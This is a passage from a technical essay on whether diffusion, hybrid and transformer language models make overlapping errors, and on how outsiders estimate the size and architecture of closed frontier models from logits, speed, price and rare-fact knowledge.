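The clearest difference came from a test of reversed recall. Autoregressive models that learn a fact in one direction often can't state it in the other, a weakness known as the reversal curse. Nie and colleagues took 496 pairs of neighboring lines from famous Chinese poems. They gave each model one line and asked for the line after or before it.

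| Model | Previous line | Next line | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 42.4% | 48.8% | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 38.0% | 75.9% | 37.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 82.7% | 48.4 |

LLaDA's training explains the result well, because random masking often makes the model predict an earlier line from a later one, which an autoregressive model never does. LLaDA was right on 42.4% of the reversed pairs and GPT-4o on 34.3%, so LLaDA was right and GPT-4o wrong on at least 8.1% of them, about 40 pairs. LLaDA was also right on at least 22 pairs that Qwen got wrong. It could therefore have corrected some of the other models' mistakes on this task, even though it had learned the poems less well overall.

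This may not extend far to ordinary work. Few questions require recalling a text backward, and an autoregressive model can often get around the problem by writing out the whole poem and then looking for the line. LLaDA also differed from GPT-4o and Qwen in its training data.

### The diffusion models of 2026

In June 2026, *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* introduced iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter successor that was also trained from scratch and attends in both directions over the whole text. It had a higher average score than earlier models of that type. Larger models, such as the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA 2.1 Flash, have mostly switched to generating text in blocks. NVIDIA's Nemotron diffusion models, which combine autoregressive and diffusion training, reach 35 billion parameters, according to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026).

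Google DeepMind presented Gemini Diffusion in 2025 but did not release its weights. DiffusionGemma, whose weights are open, followed in June 2026. According to O'Donoghue and Flennerhag's release announcement, *DiffusionGemma*, the model draws on the Gemini Diffusion research. It is an MoE model with 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion of them per token. It can also generate text autoregressively with the same weights, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two methods. All scores below use thinking mode or its equivalent where the model has one.

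| Test | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, autoregressive | Gemma 4 | LLaDA 2.1 Flash | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition math) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 80.0 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 68.7 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 39.4 | 79.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 94.5 | 98.2 | 98.8 | 90.2 | 98.2 |
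| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 375 | 600 |

The speeds come from different hardware. Google measured its own models on one H100 GPU and LLaDA on eight newer GPUs, and estimated Mercury's speed from its public service. Gemma 4's figure includes the speedup from a method that drafts several tokens ahead.

DiffusionGemma is fast because a GPU serving one user spends most of its time moving weights and cached data, not calculating. A pass over 256 positions takes about 3.2 times as long as a pass for a single token but yields about 20 finished tokens on average. With many users, an ordinary server can use each load of the weights for a whole batch of requests. The autoregressive version has higher total throughput from around 32 simultaneous requests, which may help explain why diffusion has not replaced autoregressive generation in large services.

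Switching DiffusionGemma to autoregressive generation raised its score on all four tests, including by 15 points on competition math. Its makers attribute the lower quality under diffusion partly to a short conversion and partly to training that favored speed. In rare cases, the model also gets stuck repeating a word such as "the", a distinctive but easily noticed error that they attribute to the small number of passes.

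Mercury, from the American company Inception, was the first commercial diffusion language model. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports that version 2.5 generates 1,107 tokens per second and describes it as comparable to GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting and to Claude Haiku 4.5. It also calls the model the largest diffusion language model trained up to then, as far as the company knew. Inception doesn't give a parameter count, but if the claim is right, the model would have more than the 100 billion parameters of LLaDA 2.1 Flash.

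Mercury 3 followed on October 19, 2026. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, it is more than 40 times the size of Mercury 1, accepts a million tokens of text, and generates 1,068 tokens per second. It scored higher than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of tests while running four to eight times as fast. Both are small models optimized for speed, so Mercury 3 has caught up with the fast tier of late 2026 but not with the flagships. That still makes diffusion a practical choice for a second opinion, particularly when it is needed quickly.

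### Training on limited data

Diffusion might also lead to different errors by letting a model learn more from the same text. Researchers once expected diffusion to use data less efficiently. *Continuous diffusion for categorical data* (2022) predicted this because each training example tests the model at only one level of noise.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 autoregressive and 100 diffusion models on 25 to 100 million tokens, with up to 800 passes over the same text. The autoregressive models were better at first. With more passes they began to overfit, meaning that they kept improving on the training text but got worse on new text. The diffusion models continued to improve and overtook them. On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive result came after 50 passes and the best diffusion result after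 500.

To describe how repeated text loses value, they fitted a formula from earlier work. If U is the number of unique tokens and E the number of passes, the training is worth this many fresh tokens:

U × [1 + R(1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R))]

R measures how slowly the benefit of repeating training text wears off. It is about 15 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion models. At those values, 100 passes over a text are worth one pass over about 16 times as much fresh text for an autoregressive model, and about 91 times as much for a diffusion model. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the difference to random masking, which makes a diffusion model predict the same text in many different orders, so it learns something new from each pass.

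Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, offer a simpler explanation. They trained models of 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. One was an autoregressive model that still predicted the next token, but with some input tokens hidden at random. Two others used standard remedies for overfitting: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and stronger weight decay, which keeps the weights small.

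| Training method | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.8 |
| Autoregressive with hidden input tokens | 48.0 |
| Diffusion | 48.1 |
| Autoregressive with stronger weight decay | 50.0 |
| Autoregressive with dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3 |

In Gao and colleagues' tests, hiding input tokens reproduced almost the whole benefit of diffusion, and dropout did better than diffusion. However, they did not test a diffusion model with dropout, which might have improved too. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) also added noise and dropout to autoregressive models and found that both helped but did not close the gap with diffusion. It attributes diffusion's advantage to prediction in any order and extra computation, as well as to noise. The two studies trained different models on different data, and the dropout rate seems to matter a lot: Gao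 and colleagues found that rates of 10% and 30% worked well but 50% was too high.

The disagreement bears on whether diffusion models would make different errors. If noise accounts for the gain, developers of autoregressive models can adopt it, and their models may learn much the same things as a diffusion model would. If order accounts for it, a diffusion model picks up connections that left-to-right training misses, as the reversed poems suggest, though autoregressive training can borrow some of that too. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tried several such changes on ordinary models, including predicting text from right to left and filling in a missing middle. Some worked, while others failed or interfered with one another.

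### Whether the errors overlap

No study appears to have measured error agreement or error consistency between diffusion and autoregressive models. A useful test would be whether error agreement between a pair such as LLaDA and LLaMA 3 falls below the figure of about 60% that Kim and colleagues found between models from different companies on one leaderboard.

The closest evidence on behavior comes from *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which trained a small model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens and generated 1,000 samples from each. The autoregressive model began 99.8% of its samples with the same word. The diffusion model gave 93.4% of its samples a unique opening but sometimes made grammatical mistakes. This large difference in style provides little evidence about which questions each model would get wrong, and the comparison is imperfect because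 the diffusion model had almost a third more parameters.

Researchers could run a better test with DiffusionGemma by giving it the same questions in both modes and comparing the wrong answers one by one. The published averages can't replace this comparison, since the weaker mode may have missed every question the stronger one missed.

### Weights that come from autoregressive models

Such a test would probably understate how different a diffusion model can be, because DiffusionGemma was converted from Gemma 4. Its makers started with Gemma 4's finished weights and used less than 10% as many tokens for the conversion as Gemma 4's own training had used. They say starting from an autoregressive model is common practice because it saves most of the cost. Dream, another well-known diffusion model, began as Qwen2.5.

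Like an attention-only model turned into a hybrid, a converted model may keep many of the original's mistakes. In the arithmetic example, DiffusionGemma's first pass also gave a high probability to −1, the wrong answer that Gemma 4 wrote. It moved to −15 and then to −25 only as the reasoning took shape. Later passes can remove a slip that conflicts with the rest of the answer, but a false fact that both models learned would probably fit the surrounding text and remain.

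Joint training links the two methods even without conversion. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) describes models trained on an autoregressive loss and a diffusion loss at the same time. As the researchers varied the balance between the losses, accuracy in the two modes rose and fell together, and the autoregressive loss made the diffusion mode much more accurate. The two modes evidently rely on much of the same learning.

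*Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) blends autoregressive weights into diffusion models. In six settings, a larger autoregressive share generally corrected more of the diffusion model's wrong answers, and blends near the best one introduced few new errors. Blending would be unlikely to work if the two sets of weights stored knowledge in unrelated ways. But the study compares each diffusion model with its own blended version, so it doesn't measure how often the original diffusion and autoregressive models failed on the same questions.

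LLaDA and iLLaDA are therefore better candidates than DiffusionGemma or Dream for getting independent errors. But they are weaker than the best autoregressive models, which limits how many errors they could catch.

### Diffusion drafters

Some systems use diffusion only to make an ordinary model faster. In speculative decoding, a small model called a drafter proposes several tokens, typically eight, and the main model checks them all in one pass. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* estimates that good drafters let the main model produce three to six tokens per pass. A diffusion drafter can propose its tokens together, while an autoregressive drafter has to write them one at a time. DFlash, a 2026 method by Chen, Liang and Liu, uses a block diffusion drafter. Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion can act as its own drafter, proposing tokens in its diffusion mode and checking them in its autoregressive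 mode.

The standard check leaves the main model's probabilities unchanged. If the drafter gives a token probability q and the main model gives it p, the software accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. Suppose the main model gives "blue" 0.8 and "gray" 0.2, while the drafter gives each 0.5. The software accepts every "blue" and 40% of the "gray" proposals, and replaces the rejected ones with "blue". "Gray" then appears 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time and "blue" the other 80%, matching the main model's probabilities.

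A poor drafter slows the system down by causing more rejections, but it can't add its own mistakes to the text. Apart from small rounding effects, an autoregressive model with a diffusion drafter makes the same errors as it would without one.

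## The view that training data decides which mistakes a model makes

DiffusionGemma probably shares many of Gemma 4's mistakes because it started from Gemma 4's weights. According to the last of the four views, even two models trained separately from scratch, with different layers, will make many of the same mistakes if they learned from similar text. If so, someone choosing a model as an independent reviewer should consider its training data much more than its layers.

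The way training works gives this view some support. A model's average loss can be split into two parts:

loss = H + D

H is the unpredictability of the text itself, and D is the KL divergence between the true next-token probabilities and the model's. Training can reduce only D, which reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities match, so training pushes every autoregressive architecture toward the same probabilities. Suppose 70% of the passages about a treaty date it to 1648 and 30% give the correct year, 1659. A model that fits this text perfectly will give 1648 a probability of 0.7, whether it uses full attention or a fixed-size memory.

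The argument is strongest for questions that the training text answers wrongly, and weaker for problems that the model has to work out. For example, many correct descriptions of swapped cups won't help much if the network's layers can't track the swaps. Real models also never reduce D to zero, and the remainder could differ between architectures.

### Word predictions in three architectures

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared transformers with Mamba and with RWKV, a recurrent network that, like Mamba, has a fixed-size state. They trained six small models of each kind, with 130 to 169 million parameters, on the same web text in the same order and with the same tokenizer. The study also included existing transformers of up to 12 billion parameters, some of them trained on a different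 collection of text. Counting checkpoints, the copies saved during training, it covered 1,418 models.

The researchers took more than 110,000 words from sentences that none of the models had seen and recorded the probability each checkpoint gave to each word. They then tried to predict the logarithms of these probabilities from three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how similar its meaning is to that of earlier words in the sentence.

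These three heuristics explained at most 86 to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. This peak came early in training, when the models still predicted mostly by word frequency. The share then fell, most in the largest models, but it stayed above half after the first steps of training. In every architecture, predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences.

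The small models' log-probabilities also correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher from training step 80 of 4,000 onward, even between different architectures. This is good evidence that the choice among these three designs has little effect on ordinary word prediction, at least in small models trained on about 2 billion tokens.

The correlation between models' log-probabilities is much weaker evidence about hard questions. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 and a wrong one 0.35, and another model reverses the two. The models give different answers, but their log-probabilities for each answer differ by only 0.13. The log-probabilities of a common word with a probability of 0.5 and a rare one with 0.00005 differ by 9.2. A correlation across all kinds of words mostly reflects these large differences, so it can remain very high while two models disagree on many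 questions where the top answers are almost equally likely.

Michaelov and colleagues also scored only the word that actually appeared, so their results can't show whether two models preferred the same wrong word. They note that the larger models were already doing better on standard tests by the time the heuristics explained less of their behavior, so the heuristics probably leave out whatever makes a model good at hard questions. Each test word came from a single sentence, so the models had little distant text to remember, and remembering distant text is what a fixed-size memory should do worst.

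The study doesn't clearly favor training data over other explanations, either. Models trained on two different collections went through the same phases, and word counts from one collection predicted the behavior of models trained on the other about as well as counts from those models' own training data did. Any two large collections of English may be similar enough to produce this result. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the decisive factor. Every model they tested was autoregressive, so their results fit equally well with the view that models behave substantially differently only when they generate text in a different way.

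### The words that models rely on

In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, a census of 67 open-weight models, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (October 2026) looked inside the network instead. They gave the models the same 850 documents and measured the total attention each token received from all heads, giving more weight to heads that wrote more into the residual stream. After adjusting for token position, they ranked the parts of the text by attention and calculated how well the models' rankings matched.

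A model's ranking had an average correlation of 0.867 with the consensus of the other 66 models, while the average correlation between two individual models was 0.761. The first figure is higher because averaging many models cancels out their individual differences. The second is more relevant to someone choosing a pair of models. Both are rank correlations, so 0.761 doesn't mean that two models rely on the same 76% of tokens, and neither figure measures how often their answers agree.

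The table shows how the correlation between two models varied with what they had in common.

| Relationship between the two models | Pairs | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and its instruction-tuned version | 12 | 0.968 |
| Text model and a vision model built from it | 3 | 0.941 |
| Same family, different sizes | 22 | 0.889 |
| Same size and data, different seeds | 225 | 0.821 |
| Same architecture, different labs | 28 | 0.788 |
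| Different labs, data and tokenizers | 85 | 0.755 |

The figure for different seeds is low partly because it includes models with as few as 14 million parameters, which agreed less. The average among ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters was 0.900.

Among pairs of models from different labs, having the same architecture raised the correlation by only 0.033, less than the typical variation within either the same-architecture or the different-architecture group. However, the census can't separate the effect of data from that of design, because models from one family usually share both.

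Architecture did affect how attention was divided among a model's heads. Maiorca and colleagues calculated each head's share of total attention and compared how those shares were spread from the first layer to the last. The correlation was 0.820 between models with the same architecture from different families, but only 0.373 between models with different architectures. Different networks thus seem to rely on similar words but distribute attention differently among their heads.

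Even models without attention seem to use much the same words. The researchers measured how strongly a small change in each input token would affect the output of four Mamba models. The resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.47 with the attention consensus, compared with 0.50 for a small transformer measured in the same way. The comparison covers only one transformer and 100 documents, but it suggests that the shared pattern comes from learning to predict text, with or without attention.

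Maiorca and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, two models with similar next-token predictions must depend on their input in similar ways. During training, a Pythia model's ranking had almost nothing in common with the rankings of four finished models until the Pythia model predicted text better than a simple table of word-pair statistics. The correlation then rose to 0.84. If good prediction is enough to produce the shared pattern, two models trained on quite different text might show it too.

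Agreement was much lower on artificial text such as random DNA letters and rows of symbols, where it averaged 0.409 between two models. Models may therefore agree partly because they learned the same regularities of natural language. But two models that agree on this measure can still give different answers to the same question. The census also used at most 2,048 tokens per document, too few to test the long-range retrieval on which attention and fixed-memory layers should differ most.

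### Similar representations inside different networks

Research on how networks represent their inputs also supports this view. A network turns a sentence or picture into vectors, but the individual numbers mean different things in different networks. Researchers therefore test whether two networks place the same items close together, or whether a simple transformation such as a rotation can turn one network's vectors into the other's.

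Maiorca and colleagues describe a large body of work that found similar representations in independently trained networks. Some researchers have joined parts of unrelated networks into a working network. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks are converging on a shared representation of the world. Researchers still disagree about why this happens.

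Similar representations make it more plausible that two architectures will confuse the same things. If both represent two treaties as nearly alike, both may mix up the treaties' dates. But the similarity also appears between networks trained on different data, and even between text and image networks, so it is better evidence that architecture matters little than that training data matters a lot.

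### Architecture and data in image recognition

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021), an older study of image recognition, compared the effects of architecture and data more directly. It examined 82 image classifiers, pairing a standard network, ResNet-50, with networks that differed from it in various ways. Most comparisons used only networks with 74 to 78% accuracy, so that differences in skill wouldn't distort the results. The study counted the images that exactly one network in each pair classified correctly.

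This number was lowest when the networks differed only in their random starting weights. It rose with changes to training settings, then architecture, then the training objective, and was highest for networks trained on different data. Architecture therefore had a smaller effect than the objective or the data.

The kind of mistake changed as well. CLIP, which learned by matching images from the web to their captions, was better than ResNet-50 at recognizing human-made objects and worse at recognizing animals and other natural things, a difference a user could plan around. A network with a different architecture had its own strengths too, but they didn't correspond to particular kinds of objects.

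Such differences made combinations of networks more accurate. ResNet-50 was right 76.5% of the time and ALIGN, which was trained on web images and captions, 75.5%, but combining them raised accuracy to 83.4%. Adding a version of CLIP that was right only 63.3% of the time still raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about 1.5 points, so a weaker network can help if it was trained on different data.

The study also measured how much the networks' internal features overlapped. The researchers pooled the features of two networks, kept the least redundant ones and counted how many they needed to reach 76% accuracy. They needed 2,304 when only the starting weights differed, 1,392 when the architecture differed and 512 when the data differed. The networks had evidently learned partly different things, though their representations also had much in common.

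Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of data from that of the training objective. The pairs with the most different errors usually differed in both, and only two networks used a different objective on the same data. The closest equivalent to a new objective in language models is probably diffusion training, so this result does not rule out that a different way of generating text affects which mistakes a model makes. These networks recognized images, so the ranking may not apply to language models.

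### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

The Allen Institute for AI has released one of the most closely matched pairs of transformer and hybrid models at a useful size. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a transformer with a 4,096-token sliding window in three of every four layers. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced those sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet and kept the rest of the design nearly the same. The models have 6.8 and 7.0 billion parameters, and the hybrid trained on about 6 trillion tokens.

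Unlike Qwen's and Moonshot's hybrids, Olmo Hybrid lets the delta rule's β go up to two, so its DeltaNet layers can swap stored items, as in the earlier ball example. If fixed-memory layers change which questions a model gets wrong, this hybrid should be a good place to see the effect.

The table gives scores after the main stage of training and after mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data.

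| Test | Olmo 3, main stage | Olmo Hybrid, main stage | Olmo 3, mid-training | Olmo Hybrid, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Programming | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science and math | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |

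In math, the data had a far larger effect than the architecture. Mid-training raised both models' scores by more than 34 points and left them only 1.4 points apart. It also removed the hybrid's early disadvantage in programming and general questions, which could otherwise have been mistaken for a lasting weakness of its architecture. On MMLU-Pro, however, the hybrid's 6.5-point lead after mid-training was larger than the 5.4 points that mid-training had added to Olmo 3's score.

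Some of the hybrid's lead may come from changes in training, since the two models were not trained on exactly the same data. For mid-training, Merrill and colleagues used a lightly filtered version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's data, doubled the batch size and merged the results of two runs.

On RULER, the released hybrid scored 85.0 with texts of 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. But AI2 had also removed the hybrid's position markers. A version that handled position the same way as Olmo 3 scored 76.9, so more than half of the lead came from removing the markers. At 4,000 tokens, both versions of the hybrid scored about three points lower than Olmo 3. The comparison is also weak evidence about full attention, because most of Olmo 3's layers use windowed attention.

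### Similar losses with different errors

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, tested whether models with equal average losses make different errors. They compared three models of about 1 billion parameters: a transformer, a 3:1 hybrid, and a pure recurrent model with Gated DeltaNet layers and no attention. AI2 had trained all three on matched data with the same budget.

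Late in training, the transformer and the pure recurrent model had about the same average loss. Li and Merrill then separated the tokens into groups. One group consisted of tokens that completed a five-token sequence from earlier in the text, which a model can often predict by copying. On these, the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than that of the transformer or the hybrid, which both use attention. On another group, mostly nouns, verbs and other content words that did not repeat an earlier sequence, the recurrent model had a lower loss than the transformer, and the hybrid had the lowest.

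This is clear evidence against the strict view that training data alone decides which mistakes a model makes. The models were trained on matched data and performed equally well on average, but each was better at a different kind of prediction. The recurrent model's trouble with copying also fits the phone-book errors that Waleffe and colleagues found in Mamba-2. These results don't contradict the high correlations in Michaelov and colleagues' study, because differences this small hardly affect a correlation across all words, and single sentences contain little to copy.

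The difference is probably too small to change many answers. A loss that is 0.15 higher means the model gives the correct token about 14% less probability. If the correct token had a probability of 0.40 and its closest rival 0.35, this would reduce the correct token to 0.34 and make the rival more likely. If the correct token had started at 0.60, it would still be well ahead. The 14% is an average, though, and the drop could be much larger for some tokens.

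Li and Merrill also compared the 7-billion-parameter Olmo models on ordinary prose, code and markup. The hybrid gave the correct token about 4% more probability when it was a content word and 2% more when it was a function word such as "of" or "would". Its advantage almost disappeared on long repeated sequences. The advantage was smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones, perhaps because attention can look up which bracket is still open.

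Artificial tests produced a sharper contrast. In one, the text gave two people different attributes and continued with 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler, after which the model had to name the person with one of those attributes. The hybrid did better than chance at every distance, while Olmo 3 did worse than chance at some intermediate distances. Olmo 3's sliding windows can't explain this, since even the longest filler fits within their 4,096 tokens. When the task was to close a bracket or tag opened earlier, Olmo 3 gave the correct token more probability than the hybrid did at every distance.

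These results suggest that a hybrid might catch some of a transformer's mistakes about who did what, while a transformer might catch some of a hybrid's mistakes in code or markup. But the tests used very regular sentences, so the results may not hold for ordinary questions. The tests also measured the probability of particular tokens rather than how often both models would choose the same wrong answer on an exam. Both Olmo models have open weights, so researchers could give them the same questions and calculate their error consistency.

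### An existing architecture with new data

Raschka describes the opposite case, a German-English base model released in July 2026 that uses the architecture of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged but has different training data. It has 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 26.68 trillion tokens. Like the original, it has 23 Mamba-2 layers, 6 attention layers and 23 MoE layers. Its developers documented the data mixture in full, which is unusual for a model of this size.

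This model and Nemotron 3 Nano have the same architecture but different data, while the two Olmo models have different architectures but similar data. Comparing each pair's errors on the same questions would be a useful test. The Olmo pair should have the higher error consistency if data mostly decides which mistakes a model makes, and the other pair should if architecture matters more. A fair test would also need pairs that differ only in their random seeds, to show how much models disagree by chance.

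Neither pair is perfectly controlled. The German-English model's developers changed the training recipe as well as the data, and AI2 changed some training settings for Olmo Hybrid. The choice of questions would also matter. On questions about Germany, the newer model might do better than Nemotron simply because it had seen more German text, which would make their errors look less alike. English questions would be a harder test for the data view, because both models probably learned from many of the same English web pages.

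## What can be inferred about closed frontier models

Almost everything known about the design of current models comes from those with open weights. The strongest models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are closed, so users can read their replies but can't inspect their weights or configuration files. Claude, GPT and Gemini might differ in architecture as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro do, or they might be nearly the same. If they are nearly the same, the differences described so far hardly matter to someone who uses only the best models.

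### What the developers have stated

Google has disclosed the most. Its 2025 model card *Gemini 2.5 Flash* describes the model as a sparse MoE. Google also attributes part of Gemini 2.5's improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro to architectural changes, which is weak evidence against the view that data and training recipes explain nearly all progress. *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes the same basic design and adds that the model is not a fine-tune of an earlier one.

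Some later model cards only refer readers to other cards. For the architecture of Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 4 Argon, the flagship from October 2026, has its own entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, and the statements about Gemini 2.5 and 3 don't establish its design. Google is unlikely to have abandoned MoE, though, since nearly every very large open-weight model uses it.

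OpenAI stopped describing the architecture of its flagship models in 2023. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) notes that the GPT-4 report gives no architectural details, not even the model's size. OpenAI cited competition and safety, and it appears to have kept to that policy since. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the size or layer types of any Claude model.

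xAI falls somewhere in between. In 2024 it released the weights of Grok-1, an MoE model with 314 billion parameters that uses two of eight experts per token. For later models there is mainly a remark by its chief executive, Elon Musk, who said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with three trillion parameters. That is a statement from the developer, but a much less careful one than a technical report.

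### Open-weight models from the same companies

A company's open-weight models show which designs it knows how to build, but not which one it chose for its flagship. Google's Gemini 2.5 is an MoE model, yet every model in Gemma 3, its open family from the same year, was dense. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes both dense and MoE models, and the largest is dense. Inferring Gemini's design from the largest Gemma model would have been wrong in both generations.

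Benchmark scores wouldn't have helped much either. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* reports that Gemma 4's MoE version scored 82.6 on the exam MMLU-Pro and the larger dense version scored 85.2. Nobody could tell from those two scores which model was the MoE. Google DeepMind's list of Gemma models also includes DiffusionGemma and RecurrentGemma, which combines fixed-memory layers with sliding-window attention, so the Gemma name covers most of the designs in dispute.

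OpenAI's gpt-oss models, from August 2025, matter more because OpenAI discloses so little else. Both are MoE models that alternate full attention with a 128-token sliding window, so OpenAI clearly could build such models by then. But it may have used something else in GPT-5 or GPT-6. It built the larger gpt-oss model, which has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion per token, to fit on a single 80 GB GPU, while its flagships run on large servers and have no such limit.

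Muse Spark Open is probably the best evidence of this kind, because at 816 billion parameters it is big enough to resemble a flagship. Raschka estimates that its cache grows by 248 KiB per token, about 26 times as fast as DeepSeek V4-Pro's. Meta was evidently willing to serve a very large model with plain GQA and sliding windows, so a rich lab's closed flagship could plausibly be just as conventional. Meta also runs a closed Muse Spark, but we can't infer from the shared name that the two models have the same layers.

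### The width of a model

In 2024, two groups showed that a model's output scores could reveal its exact width. The width is the number of entries in the vector that the model's final step multiplies by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary token. It is usually much smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

Suppose a toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens. The final vector is (a, b), and the matrix turns it into the scores a, b and a + b. Whatever the prompt, the third score equals the sum of the other two. The scores are three numbers, but they always lie on a flat plane, which has two dimensions. In general, if h is the final vector and W the matrix,

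scores = Wh

so every possible list of scores is a weighted sum of W's columns, and W has only as many columns as the model is wide. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, prove that a matching limit applies to the probabilities. With enough outputs, each new one becomes a combination of earlier ones, and the number of independent outputs equals the width.

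Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on open models. It gave a width of 2,047 for a Pythia model whose actual width is 2,048. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, because that model doesn't really use all its dimensions. They then found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and 1,536 for babbage-002. OpenAI confirmed these widths and the one they found for gpt-3.5-turbo, which it asked them not to publish.

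Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. Their measurements pointed to 4,600 to 4,650, but they settled on 4,096, arguing that errors can only push the count up and that widths are usually powers of two. The second argument is weak, since neither 1,536 nor GPT-2 Small's width of 768 is a power of two.

It is also hard to infer a model's size from its width. LLaMA 65B, a dense model from 2023, and Muse Spark Open both have a width of 8,192, but Muse Spark Open has more than twelve times as many parameters. Finlayson and colleagues thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about 7 billion parameters per token, because most known models of its width did, but they warned that an MoE model could have many more in total.

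The method relied on API features that OpenAI and Google both offered. After Carlini and colleagues notified them, both companies changed their services to block the method or make it more expensive. The results concern models that the companies have since replaced, and no comparable figure seems to exist for a current flagship.

### Estimates from speed and price

To produce a token, a server has to read the weights it uses from memory. If that reading is what limits its speed, a simple formula gives the number of parameters:

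parameters read = memory bandwidth / (passes per second × bytes per parameter)

Suppose a closed model writes 80 tokens per second, and an outsider guesses that it runs on eight H100 GPUs. Each GPU can read 3.35 terabytes per second, so together they can read 335 GB in the time the model takes to write one token. At one byte per parameter, that is 335 billion parameters. However, the outsider knows only the model's speed, and the hardware and the number of bytes per parameter are assumptions.

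| Change to the assumptions | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 335 billion |
| The software reaches half the peak bandwidth | 168 billion |
| Each parameter takes half a byte | 670 billion |
| The server has 16 GPUs | 670 billion |
| A drafter yields three tokens per pass | 1 trillion |

If the last three changes all apply, the estimate is 4 trillion, about 24 times the lowest figure in the table. All of these assumptions are realistic.

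DiffusionGemma is a useful test because its size is public. On one H100, it generates 204 tokens per second in autoregressive mode. At two bytes per parameter, the formula gives 8.2 billion parameters, but the model uses only 3.8 billion per token. In diffusion mode, it generates 1,479 tokens per second, and the formula gives 1.1 billion. The weights are the same in both modes, so an outsider who didn't know how the model generated text would have badly misjudged its size.

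For an MoE model, batching adds another complication, because the result then falls somewhere between the active parameters and the total.

Price is an even looser guide to the number of active parameters. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and manages 40% of its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a dollar buys 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Each active parameter needs about two operations per token, so a price of $3 per million input tokens would cover the computation for a model with 1.1 trillion active parameters, assuming the company has no other costs and makes no profit. If computation is only a quarter of the price, the estimate falls to 270 billion.

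*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of careful estimates of this type at more than a factor of two. That figure seems low when the estimator has to guess both the hardware and the profit margin.

### Estimates from rare facts

Li instead proposes measuring what a model knows. Nobody can work out the founding year of an obscure museum by reasoning, so a model that gives it reliably must have stored it. Storing a year that could be anything from 1500 to 2025 takes about 9 bits. Earlier experiments suggest that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter, so a model needs more parameters to store more rare facts.

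Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, removed 89 ambiguous ones, and tested 93 open-weight models with known sizes. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points. This relationship allows a closed model's size to be estimated from its accuracy. For MoE models, accuracy followed total parameters more closely than active ones, which is expected if facts are spread over all the experts.

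The table gives some of Li's estimates. The last four models provide a fair test of these estimates. Li grouped them with the closed models and did not use them to fit the line, but their developers have released the weights, and Raschka lists their sizes.

| Model | Li's estimate | 90% range | Known size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7T | 1.5T to 15.1T | Not disclosed |
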